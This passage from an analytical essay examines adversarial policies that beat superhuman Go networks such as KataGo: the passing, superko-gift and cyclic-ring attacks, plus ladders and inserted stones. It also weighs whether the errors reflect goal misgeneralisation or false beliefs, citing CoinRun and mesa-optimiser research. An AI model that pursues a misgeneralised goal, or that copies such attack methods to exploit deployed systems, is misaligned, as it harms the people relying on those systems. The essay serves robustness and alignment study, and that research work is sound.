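Convolution therefore can't be the sole cause of the weakness, since a network without convolutional layers between its inputs and its output heads developed the same weakness from its own games. Convolution could still make the error worse, or make a correct method harder to learn, so Tseng and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their conclusion that convolution is not the cause at all. They consider self-play a likely cause, but it can't be the sole cause either, since Ju and colleagues' convolutional network never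 used it.

In both studies, the networks' training included very few large rings in danger. Depth also remains a possible factor, because nobody in these experiments trained a very deep transformer.

KataGo's main training run has moved to transformers. According to KataGo's update log, version 1.17.0, released on July 29, 2026, was the first to support them, and the run received its first transformer networks on August 25. In September the developers wrote that training problems were probably keeping these networks weaker than they should be. Judging by its name, the run's strongest rated network is now a transformer, but the log includes no test results on cyclic positions. Even if a transformer did well on them, its design might not be the reason, because the run's training data has included such positions for years. To separate the effect of the design from that of the data, researchers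 could train a convolutional network and a transformer on the same games, then use equal computation to train a new adversary against each.

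## Which other positions do the networks misjudge?

Adversaries have beaten both convolutional networks and transformers by capturing rings, but several known mistakes involve no ring. In some, the network ignores a rule of the game. In others, it misses a short sequence of moves or treats a position like a familiar shape that it only resembles. If the networks misjudged only rings, the natural explanation would be a general method with a single flaw. The pattern reading predicts a wider range of unrelated mistakes.

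### Passing while behind

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the 2022 KataGo network when the network played without search. Training the adversary took about 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the computation used to train the network. The adversary takes one corner of the board and scatters stones over the rest, where KataGo is far stronger and could capture them. KataGo then passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too.

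The automatic scoring leaves the adversary's scattered stones on the board. The adversary's corner contains no KataGo stones, so it counts for the adversary, while most of the empty points in KataGo's much larger area count for neither player. KataGo would have won if it had kept playing and captured the stones.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo lost all 247 in which it passed and won the three in which it played on. After its last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The predicted margin was, on average, a win by 134.5 points, when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86.

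Under human scoring, the dead stones would have come off the board and KataGo would have won. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore object in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* that the adversary still loses by any realistic judgment. Others have suggested that KataGo passed because it had learned to finish games the way people do.

Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off the options that make KataGo behave more like a human player. The researchers also gave KataGo the scoring rule as an input, and it had trained on this set of rules at least as often as on any other. Wu estimated that this exact set made up a few percent of the training data, or 10% to 20% if we include sets that differ only on ko and self-capture, which shouldn't matter here.

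The objection does show that the attack matters little to people who play Go, but an artificial rule is still a good test of what the network knows, as long as the network has trained with it. A network that works out the winner from the rules should change its answer when the rules change. A lead of 134.5 points is roughly what one would expect if the dead stones were removed, so the network may have judged correctly who controlled each area but ignored the rule that decides whether control counts.

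Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo's network misjudged the games because they were too unlike its self-play. The adversary's network is smaller but has the same general design, and it predicted a 98.6% chance of winning when the adversary won 98.8% of the games, so the design isn't the obstacle.

Even the crude scripts that did badly against the patched network could exploit the mistake, because they pass whenever KataGo's pass leaves them ahead. The script that plays near the edge won 45% of its games as White against the 2022 network without search or the passing patch. A network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training lost every game to both this script and one that played random moves anywhere. The scripts usually won because of the komi. Since the 2022 network did better than the earlier one, ordinary self-play had probably begun to correct the mistake without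 any special examples.

A little search also corrects this misjudgment. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used eight visits. An adversary that simulated KataGo's full search still won 88% of its games at eight visits, but only 8% at 16, and the attack no longer worked at 32. A little search is probably enough because two passes end the game, so KataGo needs to look only two moves ahead to reach an exact result, instead of finding a whole capturing sequence.

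The adversary lost all 1,600 games against a KataGo network patched to stop it from passing too early, but the patch created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever fills one first loses their stones, so both players should leave it alone. In one such position, the unpatched network with 128 visits passed and won by 8.5 points. The patched network wasn't allowed to pass, so it filled a liberty and lost by 25.5 points. Wang and colleagues found this weakness when another adversary, which had started from an early KataGo network, learned to set up sekis consistently.

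### A gift of two stones

The gift attack works in the middle of the game, so it can't be dismissed as a quirk of how games end, as the passing attack could be. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng and colleagues report that an adversary that had started from a version with no ring strategy beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits. KataGo needlessly gives this adversary two stones in a sequence that depends on taking one back, which the rules forbid.

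Go players call the sequence "sending two, returning one". In the simplest case, it takes place on three points in a row, A, B and C. The adversary's stones surround A and B, and KataGo's stones surround C.

| Move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | empty | KataGo | empty |
| KataGo plays A | KataGo | KataGo | empty |
| The adversary plays C and captures both stones | empty | empty | adversary |
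| KataGo plays B and captures one stone | empty | KataGo | empty |

KataGo's final capture would recreate the first position. Positional superko forbids any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of stones, so KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary can then play B and turn A into an eye. Situational superko forbids a repetition only if the same player is to move both times. KataGo was to move at the start and the adversary would be to move after the capture, so under this rule the capture is legal.

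Tseng and colleagues note that the gift wouldn't help KataGo even if there were no superko rule. The stones would end up back where they were and it would be the adversary's turn, as if KataGo had passed.

In a game described on the page *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered two stones at move 206, when losing them did no harm. At move 263 the adversary made an eye for a dead group at the top of the board. KataGo offered two stones there at move 344, the adversary captured them, and superko prevented KataGo from recapturing one. The adversary made a second eye at move 347, which brought the whole group back to life. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points. A person could have avoided this by not offering the stones.

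Wu changed the superko rule in the network's inputs for such positions and looked at its raw outputs. The predictions stayed the same, although the choice of rule can decide who wins. This is unusually direct evidence that the network ignores the rule in these positions.

The input that marks currently forbidden moves doesn't help here, because the forbidden move is still two moves away when KataGo evaluates the gift. By the time the input marks it, KataGo has already lost the stones.

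Wu's best guess is that the network generalises too far from a common, harmless shape. Suppose KataGo had played the same two stones in the opposite order, A first and then B. The stones would look the same, and the adversary would capture them in the same way. But when KataGo took back at B, it would leave a stone on B alone, a position that had never been on the board, so the capture would be legal under either rule. Wu says that shapes like this come up fairly often in real games without superko making any difference, and that the choice of superko rule affects almost no other positions. The network could therefore learn that the shape is safe and never learn the exception.

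This explanation fits the pattern interpretation well, but it also fits a general procedure for judging captures that doesn't check whether recapturing is legal. The mistake happened at the top and on the left in the same game, so it depends on the shape rather than its location on the board.

Wu describes the error as a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy head and the value head. Search can correct an error that short, and the attack works much less well when KataGo searches more. Pelrine won with it by hand when the network played without search. He prepared three places for a gift and avoided leaving weaknesses in his own stones, because a threat elsewhere would have let KataGo change the board and then recapture legally. Several human attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones, even though the positions were set up for it.

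Training also fixed this error more thoroughly than the errors about rings. The longer version of *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* reports that after Wu added positions from the attack to KataGo's training, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. No one appears to have trained a new adversary specifically to find other versions of the gift, so it is unclear how far the correction generalises. Wu also found that older networks misjudge the same positions, although the adversary's skill at reaching them seems to be specific to the December 2023 network.

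### Ladders and liberty counts

Players knew about some weaknesses long before anyone trained an adversary. One concerns ladders, often the first tactic a beginner learns. In a ladder, the players have almost no choices, but the sequence can run for dozens of moves, and a single stone on the far side of the board, called a ladder breaker, can let the defender escape. According to Wang and colleagues, many Go programs misread ladders, sometimes even with thousands of playouts a move.

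KataGo's hand-coded inputs include whether a ladder works, so its skill with ladders is not evidence of what the network learned. Leela Zero's inputs don't include this, and Haoxing Du's *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* studies how it reads ladders.

Du made 50 pairs of boards that differed only in whether they had a ladder breaker, and ran the network without search. On average, the network gave the attacker's next move in the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. So it had learned something about ladders, even though players hardly ever play them out in the games it learned from.

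To find where the judgment came from, Du ran the network on the board without a breaker but copied in some of the activations from the board with one. The measure of success was how much of the difference in log probability this reproduced:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\log p_{\text{patched}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}{\log p_{\text{breaker}}-\log p_{\text{no breaker}}}$$

Copying only channel 118 in the first five layers had an effect of 79.9%, enough to lower the probability from 39.7% to about 6%. The next most important channel had an effect of 15.7%. Channel 118 contains only 1,805 numbers in those layers, in a network with 40 layers of 256 channels each.

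The channel doesn't detect the ladder itself. When Du moved a stone to remove the ladder, the network's preferred moves changed completely but the channel stayed nearly the same. Other parts of the network must therefore detect the ladder and combine that with the channel's information about the breaker. This looks much more like a procedure than a store of remembered positions.

But the procedure is far from general. A ladder can run in any of four diagonal directions, and the network appears to have learned a separate channel for each. It also judged ladders much less accurately when they started out shorter or longer than the two lengths Du used. Du suggests that long ladders are rare in the training games, for the same reason that strong players seldom play them out. Leela Zero's method seems to work best on the kinds of ladder most common in its training games, whereas a method derived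 from the rules would work equally well in every direction and at any length. Attention may make long ladders easier to judge, since Ju and colleagues' mixed network did better on them than their convolutional one.

Programs also sometimes overlook the immediate capture of a very large group, even when an intermediate player would see it. In an early forum discussion, Wu reported that, as far as he could tell, adding liberty counts to a network's inputs entirely removed its blind spots about shortages of liberties.

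Later attacks show that KataGo can still make mistakes when its inputs describe the current position correctly. The partly trained version of the original cyclic adversary, for example, captured large groups after KataGo had filled one of their last two liberties itself. The inputs correctly showed that the group had two liberties, but not that KataGo's move would leave it with only one. The superko input also describes only the current position, while these mistakes depend on what will be true a move or two later.

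### A wall with many gaps

Before the project began, one of the researchers, Michael Dennis, made a position by hand that exposes a different kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues say it inspired their work. Black has several separate columns of stones, with two empty points between each column and the next where Black could connect them. If Black connects them all, they enclose a large white group, which Black can capture to win.

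Black can always do this. Whenever White plays in a gap, Black answers at the other point of the same gap. If White plays elsewhere, Black closes any gap still open. A person who sees the idea can follow it without reading ahead, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time.

Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo struggles because Black has to follow the strategy for a long time without a mistake. For example, if White tests ten gaps and Black answers each correctly 95% of the time, Black answers all ten correctly in only about 60% of games.

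KataGo lacks the simple principle that connects the replies. No single reply requires deep reading, so this isn't the usual failure of missing a short sequence.

The position is very unlike anything from a real game, and an opponent couldn't force KataGo into it, so it is poor evidence of how often KataGo would lose in practice. It still counts against the objective reading, because it is easy to work out even though it is rare.

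### Two stones that change nothing

A more systematic test is to take ordinary positions and add stones that make no difference. If the network stores judgments about familiar shapes, even an irrelevant stone could disturb them. Lan and colleagues built an automatic search for positions where this happens. It added one or two stones to positions from real games, always inside territory that already belonged to one of the players, and each stone had to be about as useful as a pass.

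A program with 800 simulations a move, called the examiner, checked this. Let $V(s)$ be the examiner's estimate of the winning chances in position $s$, and let $Q(s,a)$ be its estimate after move $a$. The original position $s$ and the altered position $s'$ had to have nearly the same value. If the program under test chose $a$ in the first and $a'$ in the second, the attack succeeded when

$$|Q(s,a)-V(s)|\le\eta_{\text{correct}}\quad\text{and}\quad|Q(s',a')-V(s')|\ge\eta_{\text{adv}}$$

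The two thresholds ensure that the program's choice was good in the original position and much worse in the altered one. Because the examiner could also be fooled, the researchers had it evaluate the altered position after the best move from the original as well.

In one example, from a game that AlphaGo Zero played against itself, Black can kill a large number of white stones by playing at E1. KataGo, with 50 simulations, chose this move. After the researchers added one stone at the top edge and one at the bottom edge, KataGo switched to saving four black stones at E11 and let the white group live. Amateur players checked a sample of the examples and confirmed that the program had chosen an obviously inferior move in 90% of them.

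With two added stones, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against four programs' networks without search. In 58% of the AlphaGo Zero games, it also found a position where KataGo with 50 simulations chose a losing move. Because the attack deliberately looks for errors, these rates don't mean that two random stones would usually cause a blunder. Suppose a game offers 100 positions and 1,000 harmless pairs of stones in each. If each of those 100,000 combinations had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing an error, an attack that tried them all would still succeed in about 63% of games.

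Wang and colleagues also object that the added stones appear in KataGo's input as the two most recent moves. It therefore looks as if KataGo has just played a pointless move, which it would hardly ever do. They add that an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves would have much easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

This makes the method unrealistic as an attack, but it is less of a problem as a test of knowledge. Apart from ko and superko, the best move in Go doesn't depend on how the stones got there, so a network that worked out the result from the rules should give the same answer even with an odd history. The odd history does make it harder to tell what caused the error, since either the new stones or the strange sequence of moves could have made the position unfamiliar. In either case, the pattern reading predicts the mistake, and a flaw specific to rings can't explain it.

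The examples are weaker evidence about KataGo at full strength, because the 2022 network is not yet superhuman at fifty simulations, and Lan and colleagues found that more search generally makes the attack harder. The method isn't specific to Go, however. They also used it to find adversarial positions in half of the NoGo data they tried. NoGo is a related game in which captures are illegal.

### A game with an exact rule

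Go has no simple formula for who is winning, so even a network that learned a great deal from the rules would have to approximate. Nim has such a formula. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. One can work out who is winning by writing the size of each heap in binary and counting the ones in each column. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play. Otherwise that player can win.

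For example, heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3 are 001, 010, 100, 100 and 011 in binary. Each column has two ones, so the player to move is losing. If that player takes one counter from the heap of 2, the last column has three ones and the opponent can win. Every legal move from a losing position leaves at least one column with an odd number of ones.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim. According to the latest version of the paper, the program became proficient only with fewer than 10 heaps, although Zhou and Riis think one might have expected it to handle 50 or more. On larger boards, the policy head often gave the search no useful guidance, and the value head did no better than guessing. Changing the training settings made little difference.

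The difficulty is parity, whether a number is odd or even. A network can't estimate parity from most of the position, because a single counter can reverse it. Zhou and Riis point out that if part of a Nim position is hidden, the rest may give no clue about who is winning, whereas the visible part of a Go board usually gives some. They had earlier found that even a modest share of wrong labels can make a network's parity predictions no better than guessing. Self-play begins with poor moves, so many of its early results are misleading. If the value head learns nothing from them, the search can't improve on the policy head, and the next round of games is no better.

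Zhou and Riis call a player a champion if it can win from the game's normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the right move in every legal position. The hand-made position and the positions with added stones show only that KataGo isn't an expert. The cyclic and gift adversaries show that it isn't a champion either, because they beat it from an empty board. One might expect a program trained by self-play to fall short as an expert, but not as a champion.

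Parity decides every game of Nim, so rarity can't explain the failure there. AlphaZero-style training can therefore fail to find a short, exact rule even with constant practice. But parity is unusually hard for neural networks to learn, so the Nim result doesn't show that the same thing happens with liberties or eyes in Go. A rough rule is also nearly useless in Nim, so training never gets started on large boards. In Go, a rough count of liberties is enough to win almost every game, so training can produce a superhuman player without ever making the count exact.

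## Do the errors show a wrong aim or wrong beliefs?

When KataGo leaves its ring undefended, it may be playing to win but misjudging the position, or training may have given it some aim other than winning. "Belief" is shorthand here for a program's estimate of a position, and "aim" for whatever its estimates and moves serve. Better estimates would correct the misjudgment, but they could make a program with the wrong aim more effective at pursuing it.

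### Competent play towards the wrong goal

A program shows goal misgeneralisation if it keeps its skills in unfamiliar situations but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. During training, the program earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the program still dodged enemies and obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. If it had lost its skills, it would have died or got stuck on the way.

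The researchers then tested whether the wrong goal it had learned was to move right or to reach the wall at the end. Both goals lead to the same place in training, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The program reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, as it would if its goal were to move right. However, its value estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The part that chose moves and the part that estimated value had learned different things, and neither had learned about the coin.

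*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines a failure as goal misgeneralization if, in a new setting, the model is capable of achieving the intended goal but doesn't, and its behaviour does well on some other goal. A model counts as capable if tuning it to do the task would take little training compared with learning the task from scratch. The definition doesn't require the model to represent the goal internally or to want anything.

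In one of their examples, a program learns to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. If its partner visits them in the wrong order, the program still follows and collects repeated penalties, although it receives its past rewards as an input. This is goal misgeneralisation, whereas the program showed a failure of competence when the researchers flipped its view upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map.

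One can always invent a goal afterwards that fits the behaviour. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that even a bottle cap is perfect at behaving like a bottle cap. Shah and colleagues therefore require a non-trivial task on which the model scores close to the maximum. A 2023 paper on the same video game, CoinRun, requires a single alternative reward that explains the behaviour both in training and outside it. For Go, the test is whether one such aim predicts KataGo's moves better than the aim of winning combined with a false estimate of the position.

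The capability condition doesn't help much in deciding whether errors about rings show a wrong aim or wrong beliefs. In the first round of iterated adversarial training, the 2022 network's win rate against the original adversary levelled off after 14 GPU-days, less than a thousandth of what its original training had taken. The network was therefore arguably capable of beating that adversary all along, by the definition of capability that Shah and colleagues provisionally propose. But the extra training may have taught it something new about rings, rather than redirecting a skill it already had.

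### Why one blunder can't decide

A single undefended ring is compatible with either fault. Suppose a player defends a group only if

$$p\,u>c$$

where $p$ is the estimated chance that the opponent can capture the group, $u$ is how much its loss would matter, and $c$ is the cost of spending a move on defence. Let $c$ be 2. A player who cares a lot about the group ($u=100$) but puts the danger at 1% gets $pu=1$ and plays elsewhere. A player who knows the capture is certain ($p=1$) but hardly cares about the group ($u=1$) also gets 1 and plays elsewhere.

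To tell a wrong aim from wrong beliefs, we have to change the player's estimate of the position without changing its aim. Showing both players the capture would make the one with wrong beliefs defend, but wouldn't affect the one with the wrong aim. Letting KataGo search longer does roughly this, because a longer search reveals more of what the opponent can do.

With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten decisive positions that it had lost at 1,600. If its aim gave it no reason to save those groups, and it had a 10% chance of picking a winning move in each position, it would find at least eight less than once in a million tries. The 10% is invented, but the result would be hard to explain by chance under any similar figure. The victim's quiet moves before the capture also make sense if it is playing to win, since its estimated chance of winning is usually above 99%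 and it has no visible danger to answer. KataGo resigned to Pelrine after it could no longer save its stones, but this is weak evidence about its aim, because Go programs usually resign by a fixed rule when their estimated chance of winning is low enough.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies similar reasoning to programs that plan. A better model of how the world changes should reduce failures of competence, but if the program's measure of success is biased, better planning may take it further in the wrong direction. KataGo already has a perfect model of the board, and more search lets it use that model to look further ahead. With more search, it loses less often to the original cyclic adversary and chooses better moves in the fixed positions, as we would expect if its estimates were at fault.

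This evidence is about the whole program, whose hand-written search looks for high values. The value head could still encode a wrong aim. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a design much like KataGo's, in which a hand-written search maximises the output of a model that learned to predict the objective. They warn that training doesn't settle what such a model will predict outside its training data. In KataGo, the value head supplies both the belief about who is winning and the quantity that the search tries to increase. If the value head rated rings highly whether or not they helped the program win, the program would behave as if making rings were its aim.

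One way to check is to see whether the value estimate changes with the outcome. In the video game, it stayed high at the end of the level whether or not the coin was there. KataGo's estimate drops sharply when the capture is about to happen, and KataGo can usually judge the board accurately afterwards. Because the estimate follows the result once that result is easy to see, "a false estimate of winning" describes the value head's error better than "a preference for rings".

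### Passing and giving away stones

The passing attack is better evidence of a wrong aim. KataGo passed as if the adversary's dead stones would be removed, and under human scoring it would have won by a huge margin. Winning under human scoring is a non-trivial goal, and KataGo played well by that standard. The goal also predicts both the pass and the estimated lead of 134.5 points. Since the network could have won by playing on, the case fits all three of Shah and colleagues' conditions fairly well.

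But a network whose aim is to win under the stated rules will also pass if it wrongly counts those areas as its own. The attack stops working with a small search of 32 visits, when the program can look past its own pass and score the finished game. This favours the false estimate, but code again does the scoring in that search, so the result reveals little about what the network was estimating.

A more direct test would be to give the network ordinary finished positions and change only the scoring rule in its inputs. If the change affects whether it passes there but not in the adversary's games, the network uses the rule but fails to apply it to unfamiliar boards. If the change never affects whether it passes, "win under human scoring" would describe what it learned equally well.

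A false estimate explains the gift attack as well as a wrong aim does. The network's estimates don't depend on which superko rule is in force, so KataGo could be described as trying to win a version of Go that allows the recapture. That would explain why it treats the gift as harmless, but not why it offers one, because the gift would gain nothing even in that version. When a program rates its chance of winning at 98% and predicts no loss from a pointless move, it can easily choose one.

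"Win under looser, more human rules" might explain both of these cases, but it can't explain the rings, because no version of the rules leaves a captured group on the board. Adding a separate goal for the rings would make the explanation little more than a list of the mistakes. "Win, with false estimates" covers all three attacks, but it has a similar weakness, because it doesn't predict which positions the network will misjudge unless we also explain why it misjudges them.

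### Is the aim to beat its own copy?

A more plausible substitute aim is winning against opponents like itself. The value head is trained on the results of games KataGo played against itself. A program with this aim could leave a ring open to attack whenever a copy of itself wouldn't attack it, and use the move elsewhere. It would play very well in ordinary games and lose to the adversary, as KataGo does.

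Even then, it isn't clear that the goal would have generalised wrongly. Shah and colleagues distinguish between the objective designers intend, the one they build into training, and the one the trained system's behaviour reveals. If KataGo's training specified "win the game", then a program that only tries to beat its copy has learned a different goal. If it specified "win these self-play games", the program has learned the specified goal, but that goal differs from the one the designers intended.

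The first reason to doubt that KataGo learned even this narrower aim is that training on Wu's ring positions sharply changed the network's estimates, even though KataGo was still playing against a copy of itself. The old estimates were therefore probably wrong even for those games. This isn't decisive, because both sides were also learning to attack and defend, which would change the results.

The other reason to doubt that KataGo is nearly perfect at beating its copy is a position Michael Dennis made by hand, a wall with many gaps. Black can always win from this position, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time. A program that was nearly perfect at beating its copy would win every one of those games as Black. The position is extremely unusual, but so are the rings, and explaining the errors by a different goal is useful only if that goal predicts how the program plays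 in unusual positions.

A cleaner experiment would freeze the 2022 network, have it play both sides of many ring positions, and compare the results with its estimates. If the player with the ring won about 99% of the games, the value head would be accurate for self-play and inaccurate only for games against stronger attackers. If that player won much less often, the value head would be inaccurate even for self-play, which it was trained to predict.

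Even that experiment wouldn't show whether KataGo aims to beat its copy, or aims to beat whoever is playing and expects everyone to play like its copy. The network's inputs describe the board and the rules but not the opponent, so nobody can change its expectations by adding information about the opponent to the input. We can't tell from games alone which description is right, but training against more varied opponents would be the remedy in either case.

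### Stored answers and active search

Even if KataGo is correctly described as aiming to win, its network could work toward winning in very different ways. It might look ahead internally and compare the results of possible moves, or it might only apply evaluations that worked well in training.

Hubinger and colleagues reserve the word "optimiser" for a system that searches through outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimiser therefore depends on its internal structure, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. They call a network a mesa-optimiser if training produces it and it is itself an optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. As Langosco and colleagues acknowledge, the CoinRun program's behaviour doesn't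 show that it was a mesa-optimiser.

Beren Millidge, in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, draws a similar line. Direct optimisation works out an answer to the situation at hand. Amortised optimisation learns from a store of situations and answers, then produces new answers cheaply. KataGo uses both, roughly like this:

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)\qquad\qquad \phi^{*}=\arg\min_{\phi}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,\boldsymbol{\pi})}\bigl[L(\boldsymbol{\pi},f_\phi(s))\bigr]$$

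The tree search on the left estimates the value $Q$ of each move $a$ in the current position $s$ and looks for the best move. The training on the right adjusts the weights $\phi$ to minimize the mismatch $L$ between the policy head's output $f_\phi(s)$ and the search results $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, averaged over many stored positions. During a game, the network gives its answer in a single pass.

Millidge argues that with unlimited computation, a direct optimiser would find the best answer, while an amortised one would become a perfect model of its training data. In ring positions, an unlimited search would find the capture, but a network that perfectly imitated KataGo's 1,500-visit searches would also reproduce their mistakes. One reader objected that people would use the extra computation to gather new data, which could include cases missing from the original data. Wu's ring positions and the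 adversarial training helped in roughly this way.

It is less clear whether the network itself does any direct optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour it, because training has to prepare stored answers for every kind of situation, whereas a search can concentrate on the present one. They suggest that a network that plays chess well without a built-in search would probably have to learn something like tree search, and researchers have since found some evidence of look-ahead inside chess networks. They also expect a hand-written search like KataGo's to make learning another one less useful.

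Millidge thinks powerful search would be hard to fit into a network that runs a fixed number of steps and can't branch. Commenters replied that nobody knows what an internal search requires, and that the range of possible networks is very large. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a reader's introduction to Millidge's idea, treats direct and amortised optimisation as ends of a spectrum. A Go network could, for instance, check a few likely replies in familiar fights and rely on stored judgment everywhere else.

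KataGo's mistakes about rings don't settle this, because systems that search make such mistakes too. With its tree search on, KataGo is certainly an optimiser, yet it chose a losing move in each of the five hardest test positions even after a billion visits. A search inside the network would also have to stop somewhere and judge the position it had reached, and could misjudge a ring there. If it followed only moves that seemed likely, it would miss the capture for the same reason the tree search does.

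The gift depends on a sequence of two or three moves that both heads miss, so the network can't be checking every short sequence reliably. To test whether it looks ahead at all, researchers would have to find where it represents a later move, change that representation, and see whether its choice of current move changes.

### Did the networks miss a natural concept?

If the fault lies in KataGo's estimates, it is surprising that KataGo didn't learn a reliable way to judge groups after so much training on a game with such simple rules. The natural abstractions hypothesis makes this more puzzling. In its strong form, the hypothesis is that any learner that studies the same world will converge on certain concepts. For example, learners should settle on the ordinary concept of a tree, even though countless similar concepts are possible.

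In the 2023 discussion where Wu proposed his explanation of the attack, one commenter cited KataGo as evidence against this hypothesis. Liberties are about as clear as a concept can be, yet KataGo seemed to have learned a similar concept that matches the real one in almost all normal play, and far weaker players could exploit the difference to win. The commenter added that if a corrupted version of a concept is as easy to find as the original, it makes little sense to call the original natural.

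Wu replied that the correct count of liberties and the simpler running total rarely differ in the training games, so a small difference in how easily the network learns each one can determine which it learns. This explains the failure well, but it also supports much of the commenter's point, because the concept that a person would call natural had no special advantage in training. A second commenter, who had defended natural abstractions as real but hard to find, agreed that the case weakens the idea that learners converge on them by themselves, but thought a system might still learn the right concept if its designers made that an explicit target.

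Someone else in the discussion drew the opposite lesson from the attack, that adversarial play continues the same learning process by correcting the errors left in KataGo's concepts. On this view, KataGo's concept of which groups are alive is approximate, so an opponent can exploit its errors, and training then corrects them. The results of retraining support this only in part. The networks learned to answer each adversary they trained against, but after nine rounds an adversary could still beat them with a new ring, so any convergence on the right concept was slow.

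The strong hypothesis may be half right, in that different networks seem to have converged, but on a similar mistake. KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo learned from separate games, and all of them misjudge rings. So does the transformer, despite its different design. Nobody has confirmed that the mistake is a miscount of liberties. KataGo receives the correct count for groups with three or fewer liberties, and the concept it lacks may be that of a living group, which is much more complex than a liberty.

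Human illusions show that a persistent error doesn't prove that a person lacks a concept or wants to get the answer wrong. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in different directions. People who understand length and have just measured both lines still see one as longer.

The comparison has limits, because there is separate evidence that people understand length. They can measure with a ruler, explain the trick and recognise it in a new drawing. KataGo's nearest equivalent to a ruler is its search, which depends on the same network that makes the error. Its retrained networks also failed to recognise many new forms of the trick used against them.

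A commenter in the same discussion made a fairer comparison, to an opponent trained by querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times. The opponent might well find a weakness, but people would hesitate to say that Carlsen didn't understand chess or wasn't trying to win. That experiment can't be run, so nobody knows how bad the weakness would be. Carlsen could also change his play after the first loss, which the victim can't do because its weights are fixed.
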